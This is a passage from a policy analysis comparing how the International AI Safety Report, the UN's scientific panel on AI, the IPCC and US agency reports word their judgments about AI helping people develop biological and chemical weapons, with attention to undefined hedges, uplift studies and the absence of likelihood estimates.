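| January 2025 | Instructions "surpass plans written by experts with a PhD" | "Lowering some barriers"; value to novices "uncertain" | No estimate; "decades away" or a few years, depending on the expert | No estimate; some experts think engineered diseases "could be far worse" than natural ones | No rating; real-world impact "unclear" |
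| October 2025 | Models beat 94% of experts at virology troubleshooting | "Could soon assist users to develop biological weapons" | None | None | No rating; evidence "limited and contested" |
| November 2025 | None | Developers "could not rule out" misuse | None | None | None |
| February 2026 | "Match or exceed expert performance on many benchmarks" | Developers couldn't exclude that models "could meaningfully assist novices" | None | No estimate; designs for pathogens "more harmful than their natural equivalents" | No rating; "substantial uncertainty" about practical risk |

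The likelihood column contains no estimates. The two closest entries describe disagreement among experts. Both group biological attacks with job losses, hacking and loss of control over AI, so neither can represent the view of an expert who thinks mass unemployment is near but a biological attack is remote.

The report also says little about severity. It mentions diseases that could be worse than natural ones, but it doesn't estimate how many people an attack might kill or distinguish a poisoning from a pandemic. Nor does it rate its confidence as high, moderate or low. Instead, it describes the evidence as "limited and contested", which is very close to the IPCC's "limited evidence, low agreement". Under the IPCC's rules, such evidence is too weak to support a likelihood estimate.

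However, the 2026 edition does use outside forecasts on other matters. Bengio and colleagues worked with the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and skilled forecasters, to predict what AI will be able to do. They also included four scenarios for AI progress to 2030 from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. They evidently thought forecasts could help policymakers despite great uncertainty, but they gave none for a biological attack. They at least described the risk in the chapter on loss of control as having "uncertain likelihood but potentially extreme severity". A similar sentence in the biological section would have shown that the writers had considered likelihood and couldn't estimate it.

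None of the biological passages defines its uncertainty words. The January 2025 section defines "toxin" and "pathogen", and the October update defines seven technical terms, such as "benchmark", but neither gives a range for "likely" or explains how much uncertainty is "substantial". The most important undefined word is "meaningfully". One person might think a model helps a novice meaningfully if it saves them a week of reading, while another might require that the novice succeed at something they would otherwise have failed to do.

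The 2026 section uses "probably" and "likely" mainly to discuss defences, and never to describe an attack. For example, it says that better biosecurity can "probably" reduce biological risks at least in part.

The October update shows how a report that doesn't define its terms for uncertainty can misstate a source that does. Its passage on hacking cites a forecast by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that AI will "almost certainly" make cyber offence more effective, and adds "95-100% confidence" in brackets. On the British yardstick, that range is a probability, not a level of confidence.

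### Chemical weapons and the narrower scope

Part of the change between editions comes from which weapons each one assessed. The 2024 edition left out chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons because there was too little scientific work on them. The January 2025 edition added chemical weapons to the section, which became "Biological and chemical attacks". It judged AI less likely to widen access to nuclear and radiological weapons, mainly because the materials are so hard to get, and didn't assess them further. The 2026 edition also covers biological and chemical weapons, but notes that chemical risks have received less testing.

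The "clear current threat" sentence is about biology alone, while the January 2025 sentence about "lowering some barriers" covers both chemical and biological weapons. The two can't be compared directly, because the January 2025 sentence could be true even if AI had made only chemical weapons easier to develop. That probably isn't what happened, since the writers have separate evidence on biology.

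The range of systems the report counted also changed between editions. The 2024 interim report discussed protein-design programs mostly as "narrow" tools outside its main subject. The January 2025 report counted AlphaFold2, which predates the interim report, as general-purpose AI because other researchers had adapted it to many tasks beyond predicting protein structures. A broader definition brings in more evidence of biological ability even if no model has improved.

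The 2026 report narrowed its scope to "emerging risks", which it defines as risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It dropped the separate sections on bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, and left broader social effects to other bodies such as the United Nations panel. Biological and chemical weapons were one of 13 risk sections in 2025 and one of eight in 2026. They are more prominent in the 2026 report because of this narrower scope, which is not evidence that an attack has become more likely.

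The 2026 executive summary adds to this impression by putting all eight risks under the heading "Real-world evidence for several risks is growing". It describes criminals and state-linked groups using AI for cyberattacks, but for biological weapons it describes what models can do and what developers couldn't rule out, and mentions no real attacker.

### Better models, more studies and a different question

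Three things changed between 2024 and 2026, and each affected the wording differently.

Better models explain most of the change in the ability column of the table. The clearest evidence comes from giving different models the same test, as OpenAI did when it compared GPT-4o with o1. A change in the test's difficulty can't explain the rise from 15% to 80%, or the rise from 57% to 73% in how often models spotted errors in laboratory plans.

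Researchers also ran more studies, which can change an assessment even if the models stay the same. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that models had first outscored its experts on biology questions in early 2024, before the interim report came out. The interim report's writers couldn't have known this from published research. Some of what looks like progress between the editions is therefore earlier progress that was reported late. Anthropic's uplift study is harder to classify because it was both a new study and a test of newer models. Researchers would have to repeat it with a model from 2023 to separate the two effects.

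The last change was in the question the writers emphasized. In 2024 they asked whether there was proof that AI helped attackers more than the internet did. From October 2025 they emphasized whether developers could rule out such help. A small study can fail both to prove such help and to rule it out. In the invented trial where 4 of 40 people succeeded with web search and 8 of 40 with AI, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −5 to +25 percentage points. Suppose experts would worry about an uplift of 20 points or more. The trial doesn't prove any uplift, because the interval includes zero, and it doesn't rule out a worrying one, because the interval includes 20.

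With 1,000 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would run from about 7 to 13 points. The researchers could then conclude that AI helps, but by less than the worrying amount. A large study can therefore give more cause for alarm about whether AI helps and less about how much. With only small studies, the headline depends on which of these questions the writers choose.

The phrase "rule out" appears throughout the series, but it came to refer to more immediate risks. In May 2024 Bengio wrote that future threats were hard to rule out. In January 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* said it was "increasingly hard to rule out large-scale risks in near-future models". By October developers couldn't rule out misuse of models they were about to release.

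There is a good argument for asking the newer question. The January 2025 International AI Safety Report described an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may waste effort on measures that don't work if they act early, but may act too late if they wait for proof. If a mistake could cost many thousands of lives, it makes sense to put the burden of proof on claims of safety. But "can't rule out" is a very easy standard to meet, because it is true of almost any capable model until researchers test it well in a large enough study.

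The change of question explains only part of the difference between the two headlines. The evidence also changed, though by less than the headlines suggest. If the writers had asked the 2024 question again in 2026, they would have had to give a more worrying answer, because a controlled study had by then found substantial uplift. But if they had asked the 2026 question in May 2024, they could hardly have ruled out that GPT-4 gave novices some real help, since almost nobody had checked.

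## How international panels arrive at their wording

The *International AI Safety Report* calls the evidence on biological weapons "mixed" and the uncertainty "substantial". Its writers chose these words themselves after hearing from well over 100 people and organisations, and no government or company could veto any sentence in the report.

### Who writes the *International AI Safety Report*

More than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition under Bengio, two lead writers and three chapter leads. Outside specialists commented on early drafts. The writers then sent a combined draft to senior researchers, companies, civil society groups, and an advisory panel nominated by governments and international organisations. Bengio and colleagues state that they used the comments "where appropriate" and that Bengio had ultimate responsibility for the report.

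The advisory panel provided "technical feedback only". A nominee from Brazil or China could object to a sentence about biological weapons, but the writers could keep it. The list of countries therefore shows who had a chance to comment, but doesn't show whether they agreed. The disclaimer also states that the report doesn't necessarily represent the views of the chair or any individual writer. A minister therefore can't tell from the report who holds a particular judgment, or how strongly.

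The senior advisers included Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could threaten humanity's survival, and Arvind Narayanan, co-author of the sceptical book *AI Snake Oil*. Neither had a vote, but wording that neither strongly objects to will probably be cautious.

The reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, the three developers whose tests could not rule out that their models might help someone make a biological weapon. These companies could correct mistakes about tests that outsiders can't see, but they also had an interest in how the report described their products. Bengio and colleagues list the reviewers without their comments, so readers can't tell what the companies asked for or whether they got it.

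The nominees came from 29 countries, the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations. The United States isn't on the list, although it had backed the 2025 edition and is home to most of the leading AI companies. Bengio confirmed that American officials had commented on earlier drafts but declined to sign the final version. It is unclear whether they objected to the content. The US had also left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization that January, so it may have been withdrawing from international agreements generally. Its absence takes some political weight from the report but makes little difference to the biological evidence, much of which comes from American companies anyway.

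### Line-by-line approval at the IPCC

Governments have far more control over the IPCC's climate reports. The IPCC's authors draft a short *Summary for Policymakers*, and government delegates then go through it line by line until they reach a consensus. The authors attend and can refuse changes that contradict the much longer underlying chapters, which governments accept as a whole without editing. The authors must also use the IPCC's defined terms for confidence and likelihood.

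The need for consensus gives each government something close to a veto. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who helped lead the chapter on international cooperation in the IPCC's 2014 climate report, complained that year that delegates had cut almost three-quarters of the text on that subject from the summary, removing whatever made any one government uncomfortable. Because the text was deleted rather than made vaguer, readers of the summary could not tell that it had existed.

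Approval also makes a report harder for governments to dismiss, because they would be contradicting wording they had agreed to. Governments don't approve the wording of the *International AI Safety Report*, so they can ignore it without contradicting themselves.

No one seems to have directly compared how much hedging the two procedures produce. The IPCC's procedure probably removes more awkward findings, because delegates can block them. The AI report's procedure probably leaves more hedges undefined, because its writers have no official scale to follow and reviewers with opposite views can easily accept a phrase like "substantial uncertainty". If the paragraph on AI and biological weapons had been negotiated line by line, it might have used clearer terms but included fewer findings.

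### Erring on the side of least drama

Government pressure may not be the main reason scientific panels are cautious. In *Climate Change Prediction: Erring on the Side of Least Drama?* (2013), Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues argued that climate scientists tend to make cautious predictions of their own accord. They reviewed comparisons of past projections with later observations and found that scientists, particularly in IPCC assessments, had underestimated some important changes more often than overestimated them.

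One of their cases was the West Antarctic ice sheet. In its 2007 report, the IPCC projected sea level rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. The range excluded any future acceleration in the flow of ice into the sea, because the science was too unsettled to support a figure. The IPCC disclosed this omission, but anyone who used only the range would have planned for a smaller rise than many scientists thought possible.

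Brysse and colleagues attributed excessive caution to the norms of science. Scientists value restraint and scepticism, so they require more evidence for a dramatic claim than for a dull one before endorsing it. If they are right, excluding governments wouldn't solve the problem, and the AI report could be worded as cautiously as the IPCC's.

Panels can also overstate a danger. The same 2007 IPCC assessment claimed that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, which was far too soon. A review by the InterAcademy Council, a body that represents national science academies, then found that the volume on climate impacts expressed high confidence in some statements that had little evidence behind them. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 old projections of global temperature with what happened. Fourteen were consistent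 with observations after adjusting for differences between the assumed and actual influences on the climate, such as greenhouse gases. Excessive caution therefore doesn't seem to affect every subject equally. It may be worst where a process is poorly understood and could be catastrophic, as with ice sheets.

That description fits AI and biological weapons quite well. However, scientists can check climate projections against decades of measurements, while no panel has published a checkable probability of biological attack. The panels on AI could also overstate the risk, since a report on emerging risks may attract writers who already worry about them.

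### The United Nations panel

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a procedure more like that of Bengio's report than the IPCC's. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) gave the panel's 40 members three-year terms and allowed no more than two of them to share a nationality or an employer. It also required one summary report a year that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive".

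More than 2,600 people applied to join the United Nations panel. The secretary-general chose 40, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the panel's findings are "not subject to UN review or approval", so governments helped choose the members but do not decide the content of the report.

The Assembly had created the panel by consensus, but it voted on the appointments. The United Nations recorded 117 countries in favour, the United States and Paraguay against, and two abstentions. An American diplomat, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", the Inquirer reported. She was objecting to the UN's role in governing AI, as the panel hadn't yet met and had no findings to dispute.

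The General Assembly requires panel members to disclose conflicts of interest and encourages companies and foundations to support the panel, as long as they do so publicly. Ahmed (2026) alleged in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel has close ties to donors who financed the AI companies it assesses. Such ties could lead the panel to understate the risks if a donor wants to protect an investment, or to overstate them if a donor has become worried about AI.

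The panel first met on 3 March 2026 and released its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July. Members did not have to endorse every point. They affirmed "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" with the findings, where "unilateral" presumably means "unanimous".

The United Nations panel wrote very little about biology in its report. The main passage is one item in a list of subjects on which the panel "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions". In that item, the panel wrote that studies show AI "progressively lowering the expertise threshold" for developing and deploying bioengineered agents. It added that the extent of the risk, and the conditions under which it could lead to a deliberate pandemic, "remain poorly understood". Elsewhere, the panel included biotechnology among several fields in which novices "may" misuse AI, and briefly mentioned biological threats in a discussion of hacking.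 It gave no estimate of likelihood.

The first half of the main passage is surprisingly firm, given that the passage cites no study and no published experiment has tested whether AI helps people deploy a biological agent. A journalist who quoted only that half could make an admitted gap in the evidence look like a finding that attacks are getting easier.

The panel's mandate also required it to leave out military uses of AI, including those involving biological and chemical technologies. It therefore did not assess whether AI could help a state's weapons programme.

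Agreement between the UN report and the *International AI Safety Report* isn't independent confirmation either, because some of the same people worked on both. Bengio chairs one panel and co-chairs the other, and two more UN panel members were senior advisers on the February report. The UN panel also cites that report several times.

### Four phrases and what they leave out

Both panels describe disagreement and doubt with a few stock phrases. These are usually accurate but leave out information a policymaker would need.

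When a panel writes "some experts argue", readers learn that a view exists and that the writers took it seriously, but not how many experts hold it or what their expertise is. On a panel of 40, "some" could mean 3 people or 30. If most people who have worked in weapons programmes think the need for hands-on skill will stop novices, that should count for more than the same opinion from a few software engineers.

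The UN panel was more informative about the economy than about biology. It cited a survey in which the median forecast for American productivity growth was about 1.2% a year by 2030. The forecasters disagreed mainly about how labour markets would absorb AI, not about whether AI would advance. A similar survey on biology could show whether experts disagree about the AI models, the attackers or the difficulty of laboratory work.

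The phrase "cannot rule out" doesn't indicate how large a danger might be, even when testers could calculate an upper limit and publish it in no more space. Suppose 20 novices try a difficult task with an AI system and all of them fail. The true success rate could still be as high as about 14%, using the usual 95% confidence limit. If 300 novices try and all fail, the limit falls to about 1%. Testers could say they "cannot rule out" success in both cases, although the larger test is much more reassuring.

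When the UN report came out, Bengio used even broader wording, saying that science "cannot guarantee" that AI won't cause catastrophic harm, by itself or through malicious users, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Science can't guarantee that synthetic biology without AI won't cause such harm either.

When a panel writes that "the evidence is mixed", readers learn that studies had different results, but not whether good studies conflict, the studies are too weak to settle anything, or they measured different things. The UN panel called the early evidence on AI and productivity mixed and gave examples from the job market. Employment among young American workers in occupations exposed to AI had fallen by roughly 15% in relative terms, while Danish data showed almost no effect. The panel suggested that different institutions could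 explain the gap, in which case both results might be right.

With biological uplift, the order of the results matters too, because the studies that found little or no effect tested older models.

**"Substantial uncertainty"** is probably the least useful of the four, because it can describe very different beliefs. One analyst might put the yearly chance of an AI-enabled biological attack between 0.001% and 0.1%, and another between 1% and 30%. Both are very uncertain, but their ranges don't overlap, and only the second analyst should be considering emergency measures. A government also can't tell from the phrase whether paying for a larger uplift study could reduce the uncertainty, or whether the missing facts are about terrorists' intentions, which no such study would reveal.

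### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues wrote their February report to help policymakers with the "evidence dilemma", the choice between acting early with rules that may not work and waiting for proof that may come too late. The UN panel took up the idea but put more weight on the danger of delay than the February report did. Its definition doesn't mention the harm a bad early rule could do.

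The dilemma is unusually sharp for biological weapons, because the most convincing evidence that AI enables attacks would be an attack. Laboratory studies can give earlier warning, but a careful study takes months to run, and companies may have released stronger models by the time it is published.

A government doesn't always need a precise estimate. Suppose that an attack would do £100 billion of damage and has a yearly chance *p* of happening, and that a safeguard costing £50 million a year would halve that chance. The expected yearly saving is 0.5 × *p* × £100 billion, so the safeguard is worth its cost if *p* is above 0.1%. Experts whose estimates run from 0.5% to 5% disagree by a factor of ten, but on these figures all of them should support it. If their estimates ran from 0.01% to 1%, some would fall below 0.1%, and the experts could disagree about whether the safeguard was worth its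 cost.

These numbers are invented, and real safeguards have drawbacks that are hard to price, such as delays to vaccine research. But a minister cannot tell which of the two situations applies if the panel reports only "substantial uncertainty".

### The arguments for and against hedging

Hedging makes broad agreement possible, and Bengio has said that the wider the agreement around the world, the better. He also defended the UN panel's refusal to recommend policies, saying that recommendations would make its work very politicised, according to Global Issues' *UN Artificial Intelligence Panel Launches Report Ahead of Global Conference* (2026). A panel that published a probability of attack might face the same problem, because supporters and opponents of regulation would fight over the number.

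Clare, a lead writer of the February report, argued for the more modest goal of informing people. He told China Daily that a priority for policymakers, whatever their politics, was to understand the situation better. On this view, a report succeeds if a minister learns from it what scientists don't know. False precision would be worse than vagueness if it led governments to spend heavily on the wrong threat.

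In *The Limits of Consensus* (2007), Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues argued that the IPCC's search for agreement could hide extreme possibilities from policymakers. They thought that once the basic science was credible, governments also needed to hear about outcomes that a consensus might exclude or play down. A panel seeking consensus on AI risks could exclude or play down a biological attack that kills millions in the same way.

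António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, drew a much more urgent conclusion from the UN report than its passage on biology alone could support. At the launch, he said "We can no longer say we did not know" and told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). He was talking about shared rules for AI in general. Neither his advice nor the panel's would help a health minister choose between funding better screening of DNA orders and funding better disease surveillance.

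The critics have the better argument about the wording, though not about the need for caution. A panel can admit how little it knows and still be specific. It could ask each member privately for a probability range, publish all the answers without names, and state that the evidence behind them is weak. Readers would then see whether "some experts" meant 3 or 30, and the members wouldn't have to agree on a single figure. The main objection is that experts in machine learning know little about terrorists, so readers might trust their estimates more than they should. The panel would have to include people who study attackers, many of whom work with secret intelligence they couldn't share with the other members.

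## US assessments ordered by Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. In it he told federal agencies to study how AI might help people make or use chemical, biological, radiological, or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, "with a particular focus on biological weapons", but he didn't ask how likely an attack was. Three unclassified reports followed, from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the Department of Commerce, and the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, a private body that advises the government.

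### What Biden asked for

*Executive Order 14110* (2023) gave DHS 180 days to "evaluate the potential for AI to be misused" to develop or produce CBRN threats. DHS had to tell the president which types of model might present such risks and recommend ways to regulate or oversee them. The Defense Department had 120 days to hire the National Academies to study how AI could increase biosecurity risks and how it could reduce them. Commerce had 270 days to report on powerful models with openly released weights, which are the numbers a model learns during training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model privately and change it.

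Almost any technology can be misused, so the reports are most useful where they discuss how much AI helps an attacker and what obstacles remain.

Biden ordered officials to design a system for screening synthetic DNA orders and customers, and told agencies that fund biology to make researchers buy from suppliers that followed it. His stated reason was that AI could "substantially" increase the risk of misuse, which none of the three reports had yet examined. Acting before they did was defensible because screening also stops people who don't use AI, so it could be worthwhile even if AI added nothing to the danger.

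### The Homeland Security report

DHS's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office was responsible for the report. On 29 April 2024, DHS (2024) announced that it had submitted the report to the president, but it released only a fact sheet. DHS published the full 24-page report on 21 June, according to MeriTalk.

DHS consulted the Energy Department, AI companies, firms that test models, academics and think tanks. These groups would know a lot about what AI can do. The published descriptions don't name any intelligence agency, although DHS mentioned wider collaboration across government.

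The office focused on chemical and biological weapons. Mary Ellen Callahan, who ran it, said in FedScoop's *DHS official* that much of the relevant chemistry and biology is on the open internet, where AI models can learn from it, while nuclear research is often on closed networks. The Energy Department was preparing a separate classified report on nuclear threats. The emphasis on biology therefore reflects where the information is and how the agencies divided the work, not a finding that a biological attack is more likely than a nuclear one.

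On biology, DHS argued that AI makes it easier to run experiments to design new molecules, which raises the risk that malicious people will plan and carry out attacks. But Axios' *DHS* (2024) reports that the department also found high failure rates, invented answers and doubtful data in some of the chemical and biological models of the time, though it expected them to become more accurate with further development. Getting into a laboratory was still difficult, although cloud labs could let someone develop parts of a weapon without attracting attention.

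In its main warning, DHS wrote cautiously that wide access to advanced AI "may create novel risks to the homeland", according to Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team* (2024). The same article opens with the firmer claim that AI "can make it easier" for adversaries to deploy catastrophic weapons. Callahan went further in GZERO's *How the Department of Homeland Security’s WMD office sees the AI threat*, saying that AI "is going to lower barriers to entry for all actors".

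The passages journalists quoted contain no percentages and no likelihood terms from Directive 203, the American intelligence standard. This suggests that DHS didn't use the directive's scale, though reporters may have left out sentences that used it. The office worked on prevention and detection, not intelligence analysis, so the directive probably didn't apply to it.

Callahan came closest to a dated forecast in her FedScoop interview. She compared the ChatGPT of 2024 to "an undergraduate biology student on your shoulder" and said later models might be more like a graduate student. Their help was still mostly limited to work on a computer. She thought the "three-to-five-year risk" was that someone would manage to turn a digital design into something real, and added "It's still going to be hard though, hopefully." She didn't give a probability, and it is too early to judge the forecast because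 that period runs from 2027 to 2029.

### Weak regulation as part of the risk

DHS wrote that known limitations in American biological and chemical security rules and their enforcement, combined with more use of AI, "could increase the likelihood" of dangerous research outcomes, as Defense One's *DHS details how AI could amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024) reports. The statement covers accidents as well as deliberate acts, and DHS didn't estimate the size of the increase. It treats AI and weak rules as causes that work together, and testing a model can't capture that combined effect.

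Suppose 10 people a year try to buy a dangerous material, and AI raises the number to 20. If suppliers stop 99% of them, the expected number who succeed rises from 0.1 to 0.2. If suppliers stop only half, it rises from 5 to 10. AI doubles the number in both cases, but it adds 50 times as many successful buyers where the checks are weak. Tests of the model would give the same results in both cases.

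According to FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges*, DHS mostly proposed to use existing laws and voluntary standards, although it complained that the country had no "overarching legal or regulatory framework" for AI research. It suggested keeping sensitive biological data out of public training material, checking the identity of people who use high-risk tools, and agreeing on which language model answers are unacceptably dangerous. Callahan said new regulation might only address "yesterday's problem". She had also become "more sanguine" about the gaps as she studied them.

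### The Commerce Department and marginal risk

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, wrote the report on open models, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, and published it in July 2024. The agency judged open models by their "marginal risk", the risk they add beyond what people can already do by other means.

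A risk had to pass three tests to count as marginal:

- It had to be greater for open models than for closed ones.
- It had to be greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines or smaller AI models.
- It had to come from future open models, over and above those that people could already download.

In a hypothetical trial with a harmless proxy task, 5% of novices succeed with a search engine, 10% with the best open model already released, 12% with the best closed model and 13% with a new open model. The new model's success rate is eight percentage points higher than the search engine's, but its marginal contribution is only one point because 12% of novices already succeed with the closed model.

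The result depends on how the researchers treat safeguards. The closed model might refuse most dangerous requests, and a fair trial would include those refusals. If the refusals cut the success rate with the closed model to 6%, the best alternative would be the older open model at 10%, and the new model's marginal contribution would be three percentage points.

NTIA wanted to avoid stricter rules for open models than for equally risky alternatives. Meta, which releases open models, had asked for this approach, but so had civil society groups. The approach is a sensible way to decide whether openness deserves special rules, but a poor way to track the total danger, because small increases in risk from successive models add up. NTIA partly recognized this problem, warning that the existence of unsafe models doesn't make it wise to release another one.

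NTIA wrote that "No current models, proprietary or widely available, offer uplift" on CBRN tasks compared with open sources on the internet. This went further than the interim international report, published two months earlier, which had said only that there was no strong evidence of such help.

The evidence in NTIA's chapter doesn't support such a firm statement, only the weaker one that no study had yet shown uplift. A few paragraphs earlier, the agency wrote that the comparison between open models, closed models and search engines "remains unclear", in which case nobody could know that the uplift was zero. The footnote to the sentence cites no study of uplift and instead offers a "counterpoint", the protein-structure program AlphaFold. The neighbouring footnotes repeatedly cite one experiment by the RAND Corporation, a research institute.

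NTIA was more careful about biological design tools, noting that they might create new information, while language models mostly spread what is already available. The order's definition of a "dual-use foundation model" required training on broad data and at least tens of billions of parameters, and biological tools of roughly that size were only beginning to appear. A small program that designed dangerous proteins could therefore fall outside the definition. NTIA argued that the discussion should include sufficiently capable tools of any size.

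NTIA wrote that information might not be the highest barrier to making a weapon, but it didn't try to estimate the likelihood of an attack from the barriers. It thought that "quantifying the marginal risks and benefits is extremely difficult" even if researchers could perfectly predict how well future models would perform, according to Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024).

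NTIA recommended that the government not restrict open weights "at this time", and instead collect evidence, evaluate it and keep the ability to act. This was reasonable given how little evidence there was in 2024. But the agency acknowledged that researchers mostly study models after their release, so they might find proof of danger only after people had downloaded the weights and developers couldn't take them back.

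### The order's revocation

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. DHS and Commerce had already reported, and the National Academies still published their study. Their news release, *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity* (Fuller, 2025), is dated 14 March, about seven weeks later.

When Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, the follow-up work lost its presidential mandate. The revocation didn't retract the agencies' findings, and it wasn't a new judgment that the risk was lower. DHS's recommendations had never been binding, and NTIA's advice not to restrict open models made sense only if someone kept monitoring them.

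Screening of synthetic DNA fared better. Trump returned to it in May 2025 with his own order, the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025). NTI's *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise* welcomed the order's steps to strengthen screening but called for incentives for companies to comply.

### What the National Academies committee judged

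The virologist Michael Imperiale co-chaired the committee that wrote the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025). The committee held three public meetings between August and October 2024 and used no classified information. It wrote that the study "is not intended to be a threat assessment". The study covered only AI tools trained on biological data and left out general chatbots. NTIA's reassuring sentence was mainly about language models, so neither report's findings confirm the other's.

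The committee used "capability uplift" to mean what AI adds to biological design, not how much it improves novices' performance. It divided biological engineering into four stages: design, building, testing and learning from the results. AI helped most with design, but the committee thought biological AI tools did little to remove the bottleneck of building and testing designs in a laboratory.

It then judged three tasks:

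| Task | What AI tools could do | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Design molecules such as toxins | They could already do this | Designs still needed laboratory testing; harm would probably be local |
| Modify a pathogen to make it more virulent | They might model a few specific features | Too little data; biology too complex to model well |
| Design a virus from scratch | No available tool could do this | No suitable training data known |

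The tools were best at the task that the committee expected to cause local damage, and couldn't do the one that might cause a pandemic. This finding is more useful than a single statement that AI does or doesn't increase biological risk, because it separates severity from capability, but it isn't an estimate of how likely an attack is. The National Academies explained that a formal risk assessment would also have to consider intent, and pointed to a 2018 framework that includes what attackers need and how well a country could respond.

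The committee came closest to stating a likelihood when it remarked that deliberate and accidental disease outbreaks "have been rare" but could be catastrophic. It also wrote that there was "no unassailably objective formula to predict the future" and decide where to put resources. Even without such a formula, analysts can give a probability and explain how unsure they are.

### Why data seemed to be the limit

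The committee based its judgment about viruses mainly on a shortage of data. AlphaFold's developers trained it on about 200,000 protein structures that laboratories had gathered over decades. Each example paired a protein's sequence with the shape the program had to predict.

Viruses are much harder to design because their ability to spread or cause severe illness depends on many genes and on the host, and scientists have rarely measured these properties alongside the genetic sequence. By late 2024, a public database held more than 15 million genomes of the virus that causes COVID-19, but researchers had tested how the virus behaved for only a small fraction of them. Even with the harmless viruses used in gene therapy, where the data are better, scientists needed repeated rounds of design and testing to get what they wanted.

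*Generative AI for Biosciences*, written later in 2025, credits the field's progress to "exponential growth" in public biological data. This seems to conflict with the earlier description, but both can be right, because genetic sequences are plentiful while good measurements of what they do are scarce.

If a lack of data limits AI models, officials can get some warning by monitoring the data that scientists collect. The committee therefore proposed an "if-then" strategy and recommended that the Defense Department and the US AI Safety Institute develop it. For example, if researchers found clear links between viral sequences and virulence, officials should check whether AI models could use them. If someone built a model that could "predictably generate a novel replication-competent virus", meaning one that can copy itself in the cells it infects, officials should assess the risk that people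 would use the model to make weapons.

This approach avoids the need to forecast when AI will reach a given ability. *The "If-Then" Approach to AI Biosecurity* (2025), a blog post from the University of Virginia, praises it as a pragmatic alternative to blanket restrictions. However, a data trigger gives warning only if the committee was right about which data a model needs.

### The virus that infects bacteria

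In 2025, the National Academies wrote that no available tool "possesses the capability to design a virus de novo", meaning from scratch. The February 2026 *International AI Safety Report* describes a significantly modified virus that researchers generated with a biological AI model. The virus is a bacteriophage, which infects bacteria.

Whether the new result overturns that sentence depends on what "de novo" means. The committee elsewhere described de novo design as work "without a preexisting example of a design to work from". A modified virus presumably had some natural starting point, so the judgment could still hold under this strict definition. But many readers of the summary would have taken it to rule out a working viral genome written by AI, and on that reading the statement was out of date within a year. It may still have been true when the committee wrote it, since it covered only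 the tools then available.

In its much narrower formal conclusion, the committee said that AI tools couldn't be used to design and build transmissible agents "with epidemic or pandemic potential". The bacteriophage doesn't contradict this, because a virus that infects bacteria doesn't infect people. The researchers also had to build and test the virus in a laboratory, so the bottleneck after the design stage remained.

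The result weakens the argument about data. The committee had written that no known datasets were suitable for training a model to design viruses, yet the researchers evidently had enough data to produce one kind of working virus. The argument still holds for human pathogens, because a model that can design a virus that infects bacteria hasn't learned what makes a virus spread among people or make them ill.

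The bacteriophage also comes close to meeting one of the committee's own triggers. It is a novel virus that can replicate, and the trigger isn't restricted to viruses that infect humans. But it is unclear whether the result satisfies the word "predictably", because AI-generated designs often fail in the laboratory and the committee didn't specify what share of them would have to work. If one design in 20 succeeds, officials could argue either way, depending on whether they want a risk assessment. A trigger such as "at least one in ten designs replicates in laboratory tests" would have settled the matter, though someone would still have had to be assigned to check whether it had been met.

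## Other US intelligence and policy documents

Every March, American intelligence agencies give Congress a public assessment of threats to the country. They haven't included a likelihood for an AI-enabled biological attack in these assessments. ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2024) covers new technology and biological weapons in separate sections, and neither links AI to biological weapons. The 2025 and 2026 editions don't link them anywhere.

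This is surprising, because politicians and other agencies linked the two throughout the period. One possible explanation is that, to justify action, policymakers stress what could happen, while intelligence analysts rank threats and leave out the less pressing ones. The documents only partly support this explanation.

### Separate passages on AI and biology

In 2024 ODNI wrote that rapid advances in dual-use technology "could enable development of novel biological threats". Its examples were bioinformatics, synthetic biology, nanotechnology and genomic editing. It didn't name AI, though the analysts may have counted it as part of bioinformatics, the use of computers to analyse biological data.

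ODNI warned in the section on technology that advances in AI might have unintended consequences, from deepfakes to "new chemical weapons". It didn't explain why it mentioned chemical weapons but not biological ones, which President Biden had told agencies to focus on about three months earlier.

The same section comes closest to linking AI and biology where it discusses how the two fields are converging. ODNI judged that this convergence was "likely" to create breakthroughs, which "could" lead to the rapid development of asymmetric threats, meaning ways for a weaker opponent to hurt a stronger one. Its example was advanced drones. On the Directive 203 scale, "likely" means 55–80%, but that estimate applies only to the breakthroughs, so the chance of a new threat arising this way might be 1% or 75%.

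*Threat of Novel Tech Featured in Annual US Intelligence Report*, from the American Institute of Physics, attributes to ODNI's 2024 report a concern that new technologies could "expand access to weapons of mass destruction". This goes further than the report's sections on technology and biological weapons, which don't mention wider access. The biological section names only four governments as actors.

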